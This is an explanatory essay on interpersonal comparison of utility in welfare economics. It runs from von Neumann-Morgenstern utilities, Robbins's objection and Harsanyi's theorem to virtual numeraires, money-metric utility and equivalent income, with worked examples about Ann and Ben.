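# Comparing utilities between people on a common scale, and how reported utilities are manipulated

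## Why do utility numbers have no common unit?

A utility function represents one person's preferences by assigning a number to each option. Economists use utility functions to predict what people will choose, and many would also like to use them to decide what a group should do when its members disagree. This requires weighing one person's gains against another's losses, but each person's numbers are in a private unit, and nothing in the numbers shows how many of Ben's units equal one of Ann's. Economists call this the problem of interpersonal comparison of utility. There is also a practical problem, because the person adding up the numbers usually does not know Ann's and Ben's preferences and has to rely on what they report, and both have a stake in the result.

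### Building a utility function from gambles

A ranking doesn't show how strong someone's preferences are. If Ben likes bananas best, coconuts least and strawberries in between, he might like strawberries almost as much as bananas or barely more than coconuts. In the 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern found a way to tell these cases apart by looking at choices between gambles. *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) explains the method using the same fruits.

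Give the coconut 0 and the banana 1. Then offer Ben a choice between a strawberry for certain and a gamble that yields a banana with probability p and a coconut otherwise. With p close to 1 he takes the gamble; with p close to 0 he keeps the strawberry. Somewhere in between lies a value of p at which he does not mind which he gets, and that value is the utility of the strawberry. Suppose it is 0.7. (A Ben who would happily give up the strawberry for a one-in-ten chance of a banana would have a strawberry utility below 0.1.)

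The method relies on four assumptions about Ben. He can rank any two gambles, and his rankings never form a cycle. If he ranks three gambles in order, he prefers some mixture of the best and the worst to the middle one, and prefers the middle one to some other mixture of the two. This assumption, called continuity, is the main reason the right value of p exists. Mixing the same third gamble into two others, in equal proportion, never changes which of the two he prefers. This is independence, and it lets us replace anything with a gamble that Ben likes equally well.

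Swapping makes the numbers useful for more than the fruit Ben was first asked about. Suppose an apple has utility 0.4 for him, and a coin toss decides whether he gets a strawberry or an apple. If we swap the strawberry for its equivalent, a 0.7 chance of a banana, and the apple for a 0.4 chance, Ben has a 0.55 chance of a banana overall. The coin toss therefore has utility 0.55, the average of 0.7 and 0.4. The same substitution shows that the utility of any gamble is the average of its outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities.

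Differences between the numbers also reflect behaviour, as Harsanyi (2008) explains in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*. For Ben, the step from coconut to strawberry (0.7) is larger than the step from strawberry to banana (0.3), which means he prefers getting a strawberry for certain to a coin toss between a banana and a coconut. Economists call a utility function cardinal when its differences carry meaning in this way, and ordinal when only its order does.

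Nothing in the construction required 0 and 1, however. Put the coconut at 10 and the banana at 30 instead. The new number for any fruit is then

new utility = (30 − 10) × old utility + 10,

so the strawberry moves from 0.7 to 24, the apple from 0.4 to 18, and the coin toss between them from 0.55 to 21, which is again the average. Every choice Ben would have made on the old numbers he also makes on the new ones. Multiplying all of a person's utilities by one positive number and adding a constant is a positive affine transformation, and it leaves the preferences exactly as they were.

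Other changes make the numbers misrepresent Ben's choices. Squaring the old numbers keeps the fruit in order, but it gives the strawberry 0.49 while the gamble with a 0.7 chance of a banana still averages 0.7, even though Ben was indifferent between them. His choices determine the ratios between differences in utility, but not the zero or the size of the unit. On both earlier scales, for example, the difference between banana and strawberry is 3/7 of the difference between strawberry and coconut.

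### Ann, Ben and a factor of ten

Suppose Ann and Ben choose together between options A and B. Ann rates A at 1 and B at 0. Ben rates A at 0 and B at 0.6. In the last two columns, Ben's numbers are ten times larger.

| Option | Ann | Ben | Sum | Ben × 10 | New sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 6 | 6 |

On the original numbers, A has the larger sum. Multiplying Ben's numbers by ten makes B's sum much larger than A's, though neither Ann's nor Ben's preferences have changed. Any factor above five thirds would put B ahead. The original 0.6 had no special status either. It presumably means that Ben set the top of his scale at something better than B that is not available today. If he had set the top at B itself, his numbers would have been 0 and 1, and the two options would have tied. Making everyone's numbers run from 0 to 1 is a well-known proposal,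 with consequences of its own.

For the same reason, people can manipulate a planner who asks for their utilities and adds up the answers. Ben can write down 6 instead of 0.6 and get B. It is hard to call this lying, since 6 represents his preferences between A and B just as well as 0.6 does. Ann can write 10 in reply, and Ben can then write 100. Because there is no largest number, whoever is behind can always get ahead by multiplying their utilities. A planner who wants to add utilities therefore has to set the unit before asking for them.

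### Levels and differences

Harsanyi asks readers to imagine that they have a spare ticket to a Mozart concert and must choose a friend to give it to. One obvious consideration is which friend would enjoy it most. To judge that, they have to compare differences, meaning how much better off each friend would be with the ticket than without it. Which friend is already happier is a question about levels. Someone might be able to answer either question without being able to answer the other.

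Ethical theories differ in which of these comparisons they require. Utilitarianism ranks outcomes by the sum of everyone's utilities, so it requires differences in utility to be comparable between people, but it doesn't matter where each person's zero is set. Maximin, which John Rawls built into his theory of justice, ranks outcomes by how the worst-off person fares. Applying it to utilities requires comparing people's levels of utility to identify who is worst off.

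In Ann and Ben's case, adding a constant to one person's numbers doesn't change which option has the larger sum, but it can change which option maximin favours. If we add 100 to both of Ann's numbers, the sums become 101 and 100.6, and A leads by 0.4, as before. But Ben is now the worst-off person whichever option they choose, and since he gets 0 from A and 0.6 from B, maximin favours B. If we add the 100 to Ben's numbers instead, A still leads by 0.4, but Ann is always worst off, so maximin favours A.

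Harsanyi points out that comparing levels of utility is connected to comparing differences. Suppose that utilities are cardinal, that Ann in one situation is exactly as well off as Ben in another, and that the same is true of a second pair of situations at a different level. The difference in utility between Ann's two situations must then equal the difference between Ben's, which is enough to convert all their other differences to a common unit. Anyone who accepts cardinal utilities and comparable levels must therefore accept comparable differences, but someone who accepts only orderings can compare levels without comparing differences.

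### Robbins's objection

Doubts about whether such comparisons make sense are as old as utilitarianism. Binmore (2009) opens *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* with a passage in which Jeremy Bentham wrote of summing different people's happiness that "you might as well pretend to add 20 apples to 20 pears". Narens and Luce (1983) quote the Victorian economist William Stanley Jevons, who saw no means of comparing the amount of feeling in one mind with that in another. But the statement that shaped modern economics came from Lionel Robbins (1932).

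Robbins objected to an argument for moving money from rich to poor. According to this argument, people value an extra pound less as their income rises, so a pound means less to the rich than to the poor, and moving pounds from rich to poor therefore raises total utility. Robbins accepted the first step as a claim about one person at a time, but he denied that it justified any conclusion comparing two people.

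Suppose, he wrote, that you and I disagree about whether A prefers n to m at certain prices. We can ask A, or put the goods in front of him and watch. Now suppose we disagree about whether A gets more satisfaction from £1,000 than B gets from £2,000. Asking them will not help, because each may claim the greater satisfaction, and neither can look into the other's mind. Examining their bloodstreams "would be a test of blood, not satisfaction". If a visitor from another civilisation insisted that members of his caste got ten times as much satisfaction from a given income as members of an inferior one, we could call the opinion hateful, but we could not show it to be false. (The visitor's factor of ten is exactly what happened to Ben's numbers in the table.)

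Robbins thought that treating everyone as equally capable of satisfaction was convenient and ethically defensible, but he objected to calling it science. He did not conclude that people should stop comparing utilities, and in a 1938 comment, available as *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1997), he described the practical implications of the dispute as "very slender". Many economists went further than Robbins and stopped making such comparisons.

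The strength of the objection depends on what utility means. If utility is a summary of preferences, as in von Neumann and Morgenstern's construction, the objection is stronger than Robbins made it. Multiplying all of Ben's utilities by ten changes none of the choices he or Ann would make between gambles. Even a complete record of their choices would therefore not determine the exchange rate between their units, and no fact about their preferences would be missing from that record.

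If utility is felt happiness, as it was for Bentham, there may well be a fact about whether Ben's pleasure is more intense than Ann's, and the only problem is that outsiders have poor evidence about it. Ng (1997) complains that economists are biased towards preference and against interpersonal comparison, and argues for going back to happiness on both counts. But Pivato (2010), in *Approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, observes that happiness adapts to circumstances and depends on whom people compare themselves with, so a contented slave may feel happier than a self-pitying millionaire. Few would want a planner to conclude that the slave is better off.

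Harsanyi's reply to Robbins rests on human psychology. People's utility functions differ because their genes, education and experience differ. If we could list all these traits for each person, a single function should give anyone's utility from their traits and circumstances. Harsanyi admits that nobody knows this function and that our guesses at it go wrong, especially for people whose backgrounds are very different from ours. He also admits that we may be unable to judge some cases, such as devotees of an esoteric kind of abstract art who claim to get great joy from it. But the possibility of error does not make these judgements meaningless.

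This seems right as a defence of comparing happiness, but for preferences it assumes what it needs to prove. If we multiply the values of any version of Harsanyi's function by ten for everyone with Ben's traits, the new function predicts all the same choices, so we cannot use psychological laws about choice to decide between the two versions. Somebody has to pick a unit for each kind of person before the function is common to everyone.

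Amartya Sen asked whether Nero's gain from the burning of Rome outweighed the losses of all the other Romans. Hardly anyone hesitates to say no, and they don't need a precise rate of exchange between Nero's utility and a baker's to do so. In *Interpersonal Aggregation and Partial Comparability*, Sen (1970) therefore studied the cases between full comparability and none. He allowed a range of weights for each person instead of a single weight, and counted one outcome as better than another only if its weighted sum was larger for every combination of weights in the range.

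If people agree that one of Ben's units is worth between half and one and a half of Ann's, then B is worth between 0.3 and 0.9 on Ann's scale. A is worth 1, so A is better. If Ben's unit might be worth as much as two of Ann's, B could be worth 1.2, and the range no longer settles which is better. Pivato argues that rough comparisons like this are enough for many real decisions, such as whether to quarantine a few people to protect millions from a plague. They do not refute Robbins, because his visitor would reject the range as readily as he rejects equality. The range is still a judgement that somebody brings to the numbers, but people who could never agree on an exact rate may agree on a range.

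### Why measuring intensity does not escape Arrow's theorem

Sen showed in 1970 that measuring each person's utility on a separate cardinal scale does not remove the need to compare utilities between people. The reason applies whenever a rule uses reported intensities.

In 1951, Kenneth Arrow published a theorem showing that, with three or more options, no rule for turning individual rankings into a social ranking can meet four conditions. The rule must work for any set of individual rankings. It must place one option above another whenever everybody prefers it. The social ranking of any two options must depend only on how people rank those two, a condition called independence of irrelevant alternatives (which is unrelated to the independence assumption about gambles). Finally, there must be no dictator, meaning nobody whose strict preferences always become society's.

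Arrow's rule receives only rankings, so it is natural to suspect that the missing intensities are to blame. Give the rule cardinal utilities, then, but allow no comparison between people: its verdict must stay the same when anyone's numbers undergo a positive affine transformation, with a different multiplier and constant for each person if need be. Now consider just two options, A and B, as independence requires. Let Ann's utilities for them be u(A) and u(B), and let v(A) and v(B) be any other two numbers in the same order. Set

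a = (v(A) − v(B)) / (u(A) − u(B)) and b = v(A) − a·u(A).

Since both differences have the same sign, a is positive, and multiplying Ann's utilities by a and adding b turns her old pair of numbers into the new pair. Utilities of 1 and 0 can therefore become 0.001 and 0, or a million and 0, and the rule has to treat all these pairs alike. The rule can use only which option Ann prefers, so Arrow's theorem applies again. The intensity of her preference would show up only in comparison with a third option, as it did when the strawberry was compared with the banana and the coconut, and independence forbids the rule from using a third option.

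The smallest addition that helps is to assume that a gain of one unit means the same for every person, whatever their starting levels. This is called unit comparability. Formally, people may still add different constants to their utilities, but everyone must use the same multiplier. If Ben multiplies his numbers by ten, Ann must too, so the sums in the example become 10 and 6, and A stays ahead. Adding up utilities now gives a definite ranking that meets all of Arrow's conditions.

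This avoids the theorem, but only by assuming the comparability that was missing. Caradonna and Raines (2026), in *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, make the same complaint about the whole literature after Sen, which worked out what a planner should do with comparable utilities but left open when anyone is entitled to treat utilities as comparable.

### What Harsanyi's theorem leaves open

Some thought Harsanyi had closed this gap in 1955 with a theorem that derives a sum of utilities from premises that include no comparisons between people. As Greaves states them in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, the premises are that each person's ranking of gambles obeys the axioms of expected utility, that the moral ranking of gambles does too, and that the moral ranking respects unanimity, meaning that if one gamble is at least as good as another for everyone,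 it is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for someone, it is better overall.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk derive the result using an example with two people, Ann and Ben, who both like bananas best and coconuts least. On a moral utility scale, a banana for each has value 1 and a coconut for each has value 0. A banana for Ann with a coconut for Ben has moral value w, and the reverse has moral value v. The problem is to find the moral value of an apple for Ann together with a strawberry for Ben, if her utility for the apple is 0.5 and his for the strawberry is 0.7.

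In the first of two coin tosses, heads gives Ann her apple and Ben his strawberry, and tails gives both a coconut. In the second, heads gives Ann her apple and Ben a coconut, and tails gives Ann a coconut and Ben his strawberry. Both tosses give Ann an even chance of an apple or a coconut, and Ben an even chance of a strawberry or a coconut, so by unanimity they are equally good. The first toss has half the value we are looking for, which is the value of Ann getting her apple and Ben his strawberry. The second has half of 0.5w plus half of 0.7v, because the moral ranking has to follow Ann's ranking when Ben gets a coconut either way, and Ben's when Ann does. The value is therefore 0.5w + 0.7v, a weighted sum of the two people's utilities.

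The addition follows from the premises, but some people reject the premise about the coin tosses. On one toss, Ann and Ben do well or badly together, while on the other, one of them is certain to lose out. Someone who cares about equality for its own sake may well think this difference matters.

The premises require only that the weights, w for Ann and v for Ben, sum to 1, so different weights that fit the premises can favor different allocations. Suppose we can either give Ann a banana and Ben a coconut, or give Ann a coconut and Ben a strawberry. With equal weights, the first option has a value of 0.5 and the second 0.35, so Ann should have the banana. With w = 0.3, the values are 0.3 and 0.49, so Ben should have the strawberry.

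Building the weights into the units reduces the formula to "Ann's utility plus Ben's utility", but leaves the question of who chose the units. Greaves notes that a plain sum of utilities derived separately for each person is not well defined, and that Harsanyi's theorem yields at most a weighted form of utilitarianism. In a passage quoted by Mongin (1994), Sen asked for a foundation in which the individual utilities could be formulated independently and the weights would stay the same when those utilities varied. Harsanyi's theorem instead starts from a moral ranking, and the weights express the rate of exchange between people's utilities already implicit in that ranking. Multiplying Ben's numbers by ten therefore cuts his weight to a tenth.

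Later versions have not removed the difficulty. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015) strengthen the link between Harsanyi's sum and classical utilitarianism but concede that they do not show that individuals get equal weight. Mongin (2010) reaches a symmetric formula by adding two further conditions, that the individuals' names make no difference and that their units of utility are comparable.

Philosophers still disagree about how the theorem relates to comparisons between people. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk report that John Broome thought the theorem presupposes such comparisons, that Richard Jeffrey thought they could be derived from it, and that Jacob Nebel has recently denied both. They agree with Nebel. Harsanyi himself thought a rational and impartial person must act as if making comparisons, much as a rational gambler acts as if assigning probabilities. Even if he is right, two such people can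 use quite different rates of exchange between people's utilities, and the theorem gives neither of them grounds for correcting the other.

Sen also objected that the numbers describing Ben's attitude to gambles need not measure how well his life goes, a problem that would remain even if everyone agreed on the weights. If utility is the square root of well-being, two people with 5 units of well-being each have a larger sum of utilities (about 4.5) than one person with 10 and another with none (about 3.2), although total well-being is the same. Adding up utilities then favours the worse off, which is no longer utilitarianism. Greaves replies on Harsanyi's behalf that talk of "amounts" of well-being was never precise enough to conflict with the gambling measure, so he was free to adopt it. She accepts the point about weights but sets it aside.

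### The missing "outside thing"

In 1957, the game theorists Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa described the problem as one of measurement. They wrote that "we do not seem to have any 'outside thing'" that two people could both measure to find how their units of utility relate. Caradonna and Raines use this remark as their epigraph.

Thermometers show how shared reference points make two scales comparable. Suppose two accurate thermometers, in different houses, have different zeros and degree sizes. Each can show which of two rooms is warmer, and whether the temperature difference between the kitchen and the bedroom is larger than the one between the bedroom and the cellar. But if the reading rises by 10 in one house and by 18 in the other, the readings alone don't show which house warmed more. We can find out by putting both thermometers in melting ice and then in boiling water. If the first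 reads 0 and 100 and the second reads 32 and 212, then 100 degrees on the first scale equal 180 on the second, so the two houses warmed by the same amount.

The ice and the boiling water correspond to Harsanyi's two matched levels. They can be used to match the two scales because there are physical reasons, independent of either thermometer, to think that melting ice is equally cold for both. By contrast, if Ann and then Ben are given a banana, each can place it on their own scale, but nothing outside those scales shows that it does them equal good. The same doubt applies to money, the most commonly proposed alternative.

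## Can a good that everyone wants supply the unit?

Money would supply a common unit if each person's utility were a personal term plus the number of pounds they hold. Ann's utility would be a + m and Ben's would be b + m, where a and b depend on the option the group chooses and m is the person's own money. Economists call utilities of this form quasilinear. If a is 10 higher under option A than under option B, Ann will pay up to £10 to have A instead of B, whether she owns £100 or £100,000. Ben will also pay up to £10 for a difference of 10 in b. The pound is then their numeraire, the good whose units are used to measure value.

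Ben can no longer multiply his utilities by ten, because an extra pound would then add 10 to his utility instead of 1. He can still exaggerate, but only by making a false claim, such as that he would pay £60 for B when he would pay only £6. Someone can test that claim by charging him for B, which is the idea behind taxes that induce honest reports.

### Side payments

Suppose option A is worth £10 more than option B to Ann, and B is worth £6 more than A to Ben. If they choose A and Ann pays Ben £8, both are £2 better off than they would be under B. Ben could not pay Ann enough to accept B instead, since she would want at least £10 and he would offer at most £6. The total surplus is therefore £4 larger under A, however they divide it.

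An essay called *The Geometric Importance of Side Payments* uses a more extreme case. Alice and Bob have to split 100 tokens, which Alice can exchange for a cent each and Bob for $10 million each. If only tokens can change hands, standard bargaining theory gives them 50 each, because its answer doesn't depend on the size of each person's unit and the problem is otherwise symmetric. But Alice's 50 tokens are worth 50 cents to her and $500 million to Bob, so both gain if Bob takes all 100 tokens and pays her. When everyone has enough money to pay for any change, every efficient agreement yields the same total, so the group can choose an option first and divide the gains afterwards. That total doesn't determine how to divide the gains, though. A commenter on the essay objected that splitting the billion dollars equally gives no weight to how much better Bob is at exchanging tokens.

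All of this depends on people valuing money in a particular way. Shubik (1966), in *Measurable, Transferable, Comparable Utility and Money*, separates two assumptions. The first is that the amount of money Ann would give up for other goods doesn't depend on how much money she has. The second, which is stronger, is that each extra pound adds the same amount to her utility. If her utility for gambles is the square root of a + m, she will still pay £10 for A at any level of wealth, but she will refuse a fair bet. Her surplus in pounds then differs from her von Neumann–Morgenstern utility, so adding up people's surpluses doesn't add up their utilities.

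The stronger assumption fails badly when the stakes are large. Daniel Bernoulli analysed a game that his cousin Nicolaus devised. The player tosses a coin until the first head, and gets £2 if it comes on the first toss, £4 if on the second, £8 if on the third, and so on. Each possible ending adds £1 to the average winnings, so the average is infinite. Someone whose utility was linear in money would therefore give up everything they owned to play, but hardly anyone would do that. If utility is the logarithm of the winnings, playing is only as good as getting £4 for certain. Shubik concludes that linear utility is unreasonable over a large range, although it may be a fair approximation when people are buying one small item.

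### Virtual commodities

Caradonna and Raines keep the feature of money that makes it useful and drop the requirement that the unit be a physical good. Giving someone t more pounds turns one state of the world into another, and in the quasilinear case it raises their utility by t. Any other way of changing the state could play the same role if it worked like adding a quantity. A virtual commodity is therefore a family of transformations φ_t, one for each number t, that turn social states into other social states and satisfy

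φ_0(x) = x and φ_s(φ_t(x)) = φ_{s+t}(x).

Adding nothing changes nothing, and adding t and then s is the same as adding s + t at once. (Some amounts may be impossible to add or take away, and the conditions then apply only to the possible ones.) The virtual commodity is a unit for a utility function u if

u(φ_t(x)) = u(x) + t

for every state x and every feasible t.

A virtual commodity can measure Ann's utility if her preferences satisfy two axioms given by Caradonna and Raines. Invariance requires that if she prefers x to y, she still does when we add the same amount of the commodity to both. Monotonicity requires that she always prefers more of the commodity to less. If both axioms hold, they call the commodity a virtual numeraire for Ann. To measure how much better y is for her than x, we add the commodity to x until she is indifferent between the result and y. The amount added is the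 difference in utility. If no single addition is large enough, several in a row will be.

Every virtual numeraire for Ann is the unit of some utility function that represents her preferences, and every such function has a virtual numeraire as its unit. The unit determines the function apart from a constant. On this definition, utilities are interpersonally comparable when the same virtual commodity is a unit for all the people being compared. Caradonna and Raines offer this commodity as the "outside thing" that Luce and Raiffa could not find, because the transformations can be described without mentioning anybody's preferences. They claim that a planner who treats differences in these utilities as lying on one scale is being consistent, but they don't claim that people whose utilities share a unit have equally strong feelings.

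The transformation need not add a fixed amount of a good. For bundles of food and fuel, φ_t could multiply both quantities by e^t, so that increasing t by 0.69 doubles the bundle. If Ann's utility is ½ ln(food) + ½ ln(fuel) and Ben's is 0.8 ln(food) + 0.2 ln(fuel), doubling any bundle raises both utilities by 0.69. Proportional growth therefore gives them a common unit, even though an extra kilo of food benefits each of them less the more food they already have. Each bundle can also be described by its overall size and its mix of goods. Each utility is then the logarithm of the size plus a personal term that depends on the mix, which is the quasilinear form again. Apart from a technical condition, utilities share a unit exactly when some redescription of the states makes them all quasilinear in the same good.

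### When do utilities share a unit?

Sometimes no unit exists. If Ann and Ben are dividing a cake and each cares only about their own slice, every change that helps one hurts the other, so nothing can serve as a good that both want. Even a change that benefits everybody can supply the unit only if it raises all their utilities at the same rate.

Caradonna and Raines show that, under a mild regularity condition, people's utilities have a common unit exactly when no state has weights that sum to 1 and make the weighted sum of people's gains zero for every small change. In one of their examples, three households fail this test at a certain bundle. Six times the first household's gain, minus nine times the second's, plus four times the third's, is zero for any small change. A common unit would require a change that raises all three utilities at a rate of one, but that change would make the sum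 6 − 9 + 4 = 1. No such change can exist, so the three utilities have no common unit.

If Ann and Ben rank all states the same way, their utilities can share a unit only if they differ by an added constant, so Ben's numbers can't be ten times Ann's. But two people who each want money for themselves don't rank social states the same way, because Ann wants Ann to have the money and Ben wants Ben to have it. The result therefore doesn't refute Robbins's visitor, who thought that his caste got ten times as much satisfaction from an income as another caste did.

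Suppose a state consists of Ann's income and Ben's income, and Ann's utility is her income in pounds while Ben's is ten times his. The transformation that gives Ann £1 and Ben 10p raises each utility by one. It satisfies every condition, so the utilities count as comparable, even with Ben's factor of ten. If his utility were a thousand times his income, giving him a tenth of a penny would work equally well. The test therefore implies that any utility functions have a common unit whenever people care only about their own consumption. The transformation can be described without mentioning preferences, but treating £1 for Ann as the same quantity as 10p for Ben still needs a justification.

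The definition is much more restrictive when many people care about the same few features of the world. If there are more people than features and their preferences vary enough, a handful of numbers is enough to specify each possible unit near any given state, and there may be no possible units.

### From a common unit to a sum

The only changes that always preserve comparability in this sense are multiplying everyone's utilities by the same number and adding a separate constant to each person's. This is the unit comparability that Sen and others simply assumed. Caradonna and Raines then require a planner's ranking of states to meet four conditions. It must stay the same under those changes, satisfy Arrow's independence condition, place a state higher if it is better for someone and worse for nobody, and not depend on which person has which utility function (anonymity). The only rule that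 meets all four is to rank states by the sum of utilities.

For two people the proof is short. Together, independence and the condition about benefiting someone mean that the planner can rank states by the utility numbers alone. By anonymity, 5 for Ann and 0 for Ben is exactly as good as 0 for Ann and 5 for Ben. Adding a constant to each person's numbers doesn't change the ranking, even if the constants differ, so we can add 20 to Ann's and 3 to Ben's, which makes 25 and 3 as good as 20 and 8. The same argument works for any numbers in place of 5, 20 and 3, so states with the same sum are equally good. A state with a larger sum is better than some state with the smaller sum in which both people are worse off, and therefore better than every state with that smaller sum.

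The premises limit how egalitarian the conclusion can be. A virtual commodity measures differences in utility, not levels, so a planner who may use nothing else can't tell who is badly off, which rules out maximin from the start. Anonymity guarantees equal weights only for utilities already measured in the chosen unit. If the unit is £1 for Ann and 10p for Ben, equal weights make £1 for Ben count as much as £10 for Ann.

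### Different units, different rankings

Most sets of preferences that allow one common unit allow several. Caradonna and Raines illustrate this with lotteries over sums of money, where everybody prefers more to less. Suppose a single draw decides whether Ann and Ben each get £0, £50 or £100. On a scale from 0 to 1, £50 is worth 0.9 to Ann, who is cautious, and 0.2 to Ben, who likes risk. They must choose between £50 each for certain and a coin toss that gives them both £0 or both £100. Ann prefers the £50 and Ben prefers the toss.

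One way to construct a unit is to take a shift of a fixed amount of probability from a worse prize to a better one, and rescale utilities so that this shift is worth the same to both people. The sum of the rescaled utilities is then a weighted sum of the original ones, as in Harsanyi's theorem, with weights that depend on the prizes chosen. If the shift is from the worst prize to the best, everyone's utilities have the same range. The result is relative utilitarianism, which rescales each person's utilities to run from 0 to 1 and picks the option with the largest sum.

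Another kind of unit is a change that multiplies the chance of every prize except the worst by a common factor. This change multiplies each person's utility, measured from the worst prize, by the same factor, so the logarithm of that utility rises by the same amount for everyone. The sum of these logarithms ranks options in the same order as the product of the utilities, a rule known as the Nash product.

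| What the unit does | Total for £50 | Total for coin toss | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shifts probability from £0 to £100 | 1.10 | 1.00 | £50 |
| Shifts probability from £0 to £50 | 2.00 | 3.06 | Coin toss |
| Shifts probability from £50 to £100 | 9.25 | 5.63 | £50 |
| Scales up the chances of £50 and £100 | −1.71 | −1.39 | Coin toss |

All four units satisfy the definition, but two favour the toss and two oppose it. The second favours it because £50 is worth little to Ben compared with £100, so using £50 as the unit makes his utilities large. The third opposes it because the unit is the step from £50 to £100, which is worth very little to Ann, so her utilities are large instead.

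Caradonna and Raines prove that when people's preferences are varied enough, every common unit for lotteries is one of these two kinds or a mixture of them. This rules out a lot. For example, a planner can't square everyone's utilities before adding them and say that the results are in a common unit. But the long dispute between supporters of Harsanyi's sum, relative utilitarianism and the Nash product is about which unit to use, and Caradonna and Raines accept that it has to be settled on economic or moral grounds from outside the theory.

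### Money-metric utility

Applied economists have often used money as the unit without assuming quasilinear preferences. They fix reference prices and find the smallest income that would let the person buy something they like at least as much as what they have. That income is the person's money-metric utility.

Suppose Ann and Ben each have three cups of tea. Ann likes coffee just as much as tea, while Ben drinks only tea. At reference prices of £2 for tea and £1 for coffee, Ann would need only £3 to be equally well off, because she could buy three coffees, but Ben would need £6. An extra cup of tea adds £1 to Ann's number and £2 to Ben's, so a planner who adds them will give the cup to Ben. If the reference prices are £1 for tea and £2 for coffee, both start at £3 and the extra cup adds £1 to either. Both sets of prices preserve each person's own ranking of bundles, but the exchange rate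 between Ann and Ben depends on which set is used, and neither of them may ever have to pay those prices.

Paul Samuelson, whose 1974 essay made the measure popular, expected economists to add these numbers up and warned them against it. Schlee and Khan (2020), in *Money-Metrics in Applied Welfare Analysis*, quote him as calling it "an illogical perversion" to think that maximising the sum was ethically justified. They defend the sum for a more modest purpose. They prove that if the reference prices are those of a competitive market equilibrium, the sum is at its maximum at that equilibrium, whether goods are spread evenly or one person has everything. Where the measure changes smoothly, if a small change raises the sum, the winners could compensate the losers and still come out ahead. The sum is therefore good for detecting waste, but it doesn't take into account whether the winners actually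 compensate the losers.

In *Money metric utilitarianism*, Chambers and Hayashi (2008) explain why this approach ignores distribution. They consider a planner who knows only the total quantities of goods and which totals would be enough to keep everyone at least as well off as now, and so can't take account of who has what. Given a few standard axioms, this planner has to rank outcomes by the sum of money metrics, possibly averaged over several sets of prices. Chambers and Hayashi also mention David Donaldson's warning that high reference prices for luxuries give extra weight to the wealthy.

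Caradonna and Raines illustrate a further objection with a choice between two taxes. Three households have incomes of 1, 1 and 2, and spend 20%, 50% and 80% of their income, respectively, on the first of two goods. Each good costs 1. Reform A raises the price of the first good by about 43%, and reform B raises the price of the second by about 59%. Counting only first-order effects, each reform brings in one unit of revenue.

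Their common unit is the one from the food and fuel example, a proportional increase in everything a household consumes. A household's loss is then the share of its budget spent on the taxed good, multiplied by the price rise. The shares for each good sum to 1.5, so total losses are 0.65 under A and 0.88 under B, and A is better. Money metrics at reference prices of 2 and 1 reverse the ranking. The last two rows of the table apply the same formula to other reference prices.

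| Measure of loss | Reform A | Reform B | Better reform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional unit | 0.65 | 0.88 | A |
| Money metric, reference prices 2 and 1 | 1.55 | 1.31 | B |
| Money metric, reference prices 1 and 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | Tie |
| Money metric, reference prices 1 and 2 | 1.21 | 1.44 | A |

The richest household spends most of its money on the first good, so reform A costs it a lot. The proportional unit measures that loss as a share of the household's larger budget, whereas the money metric measures the amount. Doubling the reference price of the first good gives still more weight to the households that like it most.

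Caradonna and Raines call the money-metric sum incoherent because the three money metrics, which failed the test above, have no common unit. But they get this result by requiring one transformation of bundles to work for all three households. If a state lists each household's bundle separately, a transformation can give every household whatever goods raise its own money metric by £1, and the utilities pass the test. A planner who believes that a pound of spending power is the right unit can therefore be consistent. The more serious problem is that a pound may not be worth the same to everyone.

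### A pound to the rich and a pound to the poor

If Ann has £100 and would pay up to £20 for Harsanyi's spare concert ticket, while Ben has £10,000 and would pay up to £100, an auction gives the ticket to Ben. But if well-being rises with the logarithm of money, losing £20 would lower Ann's well-being by 0.22, while losing £100 would lower Ben's by 0.01. The ticket therefore adds about 22 times as much to her well-being as to his, and he outbids her because each pound matters less to him.

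Willingness to pay can still show when a trade would benefit both people. If we give Ann the ticket, she can sell it to Ben for £60 and both will be happier. But the bids are a bad guide to what to do if Ben will get the ticket and Ann will get nothing, which is the usual situation when a government adds up the benefits of a road or an airport without compensating the losers.

The case for remedying this by giving more weight to Ann's pounds rests on the inference from one person to two that Robbins rejected. Murray Rothbard's essay *Toward a Reconstruction of Utility and Welfare Economics* traces that case to neoclassical economists led by A. C. Pigou. The logarithm in the ticket example is also an assumption about how Ann's well-being compares with Ben's, and their bids don't establish it. Using the proportional unit in the tax example requires a similar assumption, that losing 1% of one's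 consumption is equally bad for everybody.

Marc Fleurbaey and his co-authors reply that a planner can measure how well off people are in money without counting every pound equally. A person's equivalent income is the income that would leave them as well off, in their own view, if they also had certain reference conditions, such as standard prices or good health. If Ann is ill and earns £30,000, but thinks she would be just as well off healthy with £22,000, her equivalent income is £22,000. Money-metric utility is equivalent income with reference values for prices alone. Two people with the same equivalent income count as equally well off, and the planner can give priority to people whose equivalent income is lower.

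A policy might raise Ann's equivalent income from £10,000 to £11,000 and lower Ben's from £40,000 to £38,000. The sum would fall by £1,000, so a planner who adds the incomes would reject the policy. A planner who adds their square roots would also reject it, narrowly, while one who adds their logarithms or uses maximin would approve it. Preferences determine the four incomes once the reference conditions are fixed, but how much priority to give Ann is a separate moral choice.

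Some economists have thought that anyone who uses money metrics has to adopt maximin or something close to it. Bosmans, Decancq and Ooghe (2018), in *Who's afraid of aggregating money metrics?*, trace this view to a 1988 result by Charles Blackorby and David Donaldson. Moving goods from a richer person to a poorer one with the same tastes can lower the richer person's money metric by far more than it raises the poorer person's, so the only way to approve of every such transfer is to give absolute priority to the worse off. Blackorby and Donaldson took this as a reason to abandon money metrics, while Fleurbaey and François Maniquet took it as a reason to adopt maximin.

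Bosmans and colleagues reject the premise that both sides share. A transfer of goods that reduces inequality may also create waste, by leaving people with combinations that suit them less well. If we require only that we approve transfers that cause no waste, we can give the worse off any degree of priority, from none to almost absolute. Bosmans and colleagues also prove that, given their other axioms, the numbers to be aggregated must be money metrics. One of those axioms already assumes that people's situations should be compared using a common set of reference bundles, which someone who cares about felt happiness would not accept. Adler (2014), in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons*, prefers to base comparisons on how observers who care about each person would rank the lives those people might lead.

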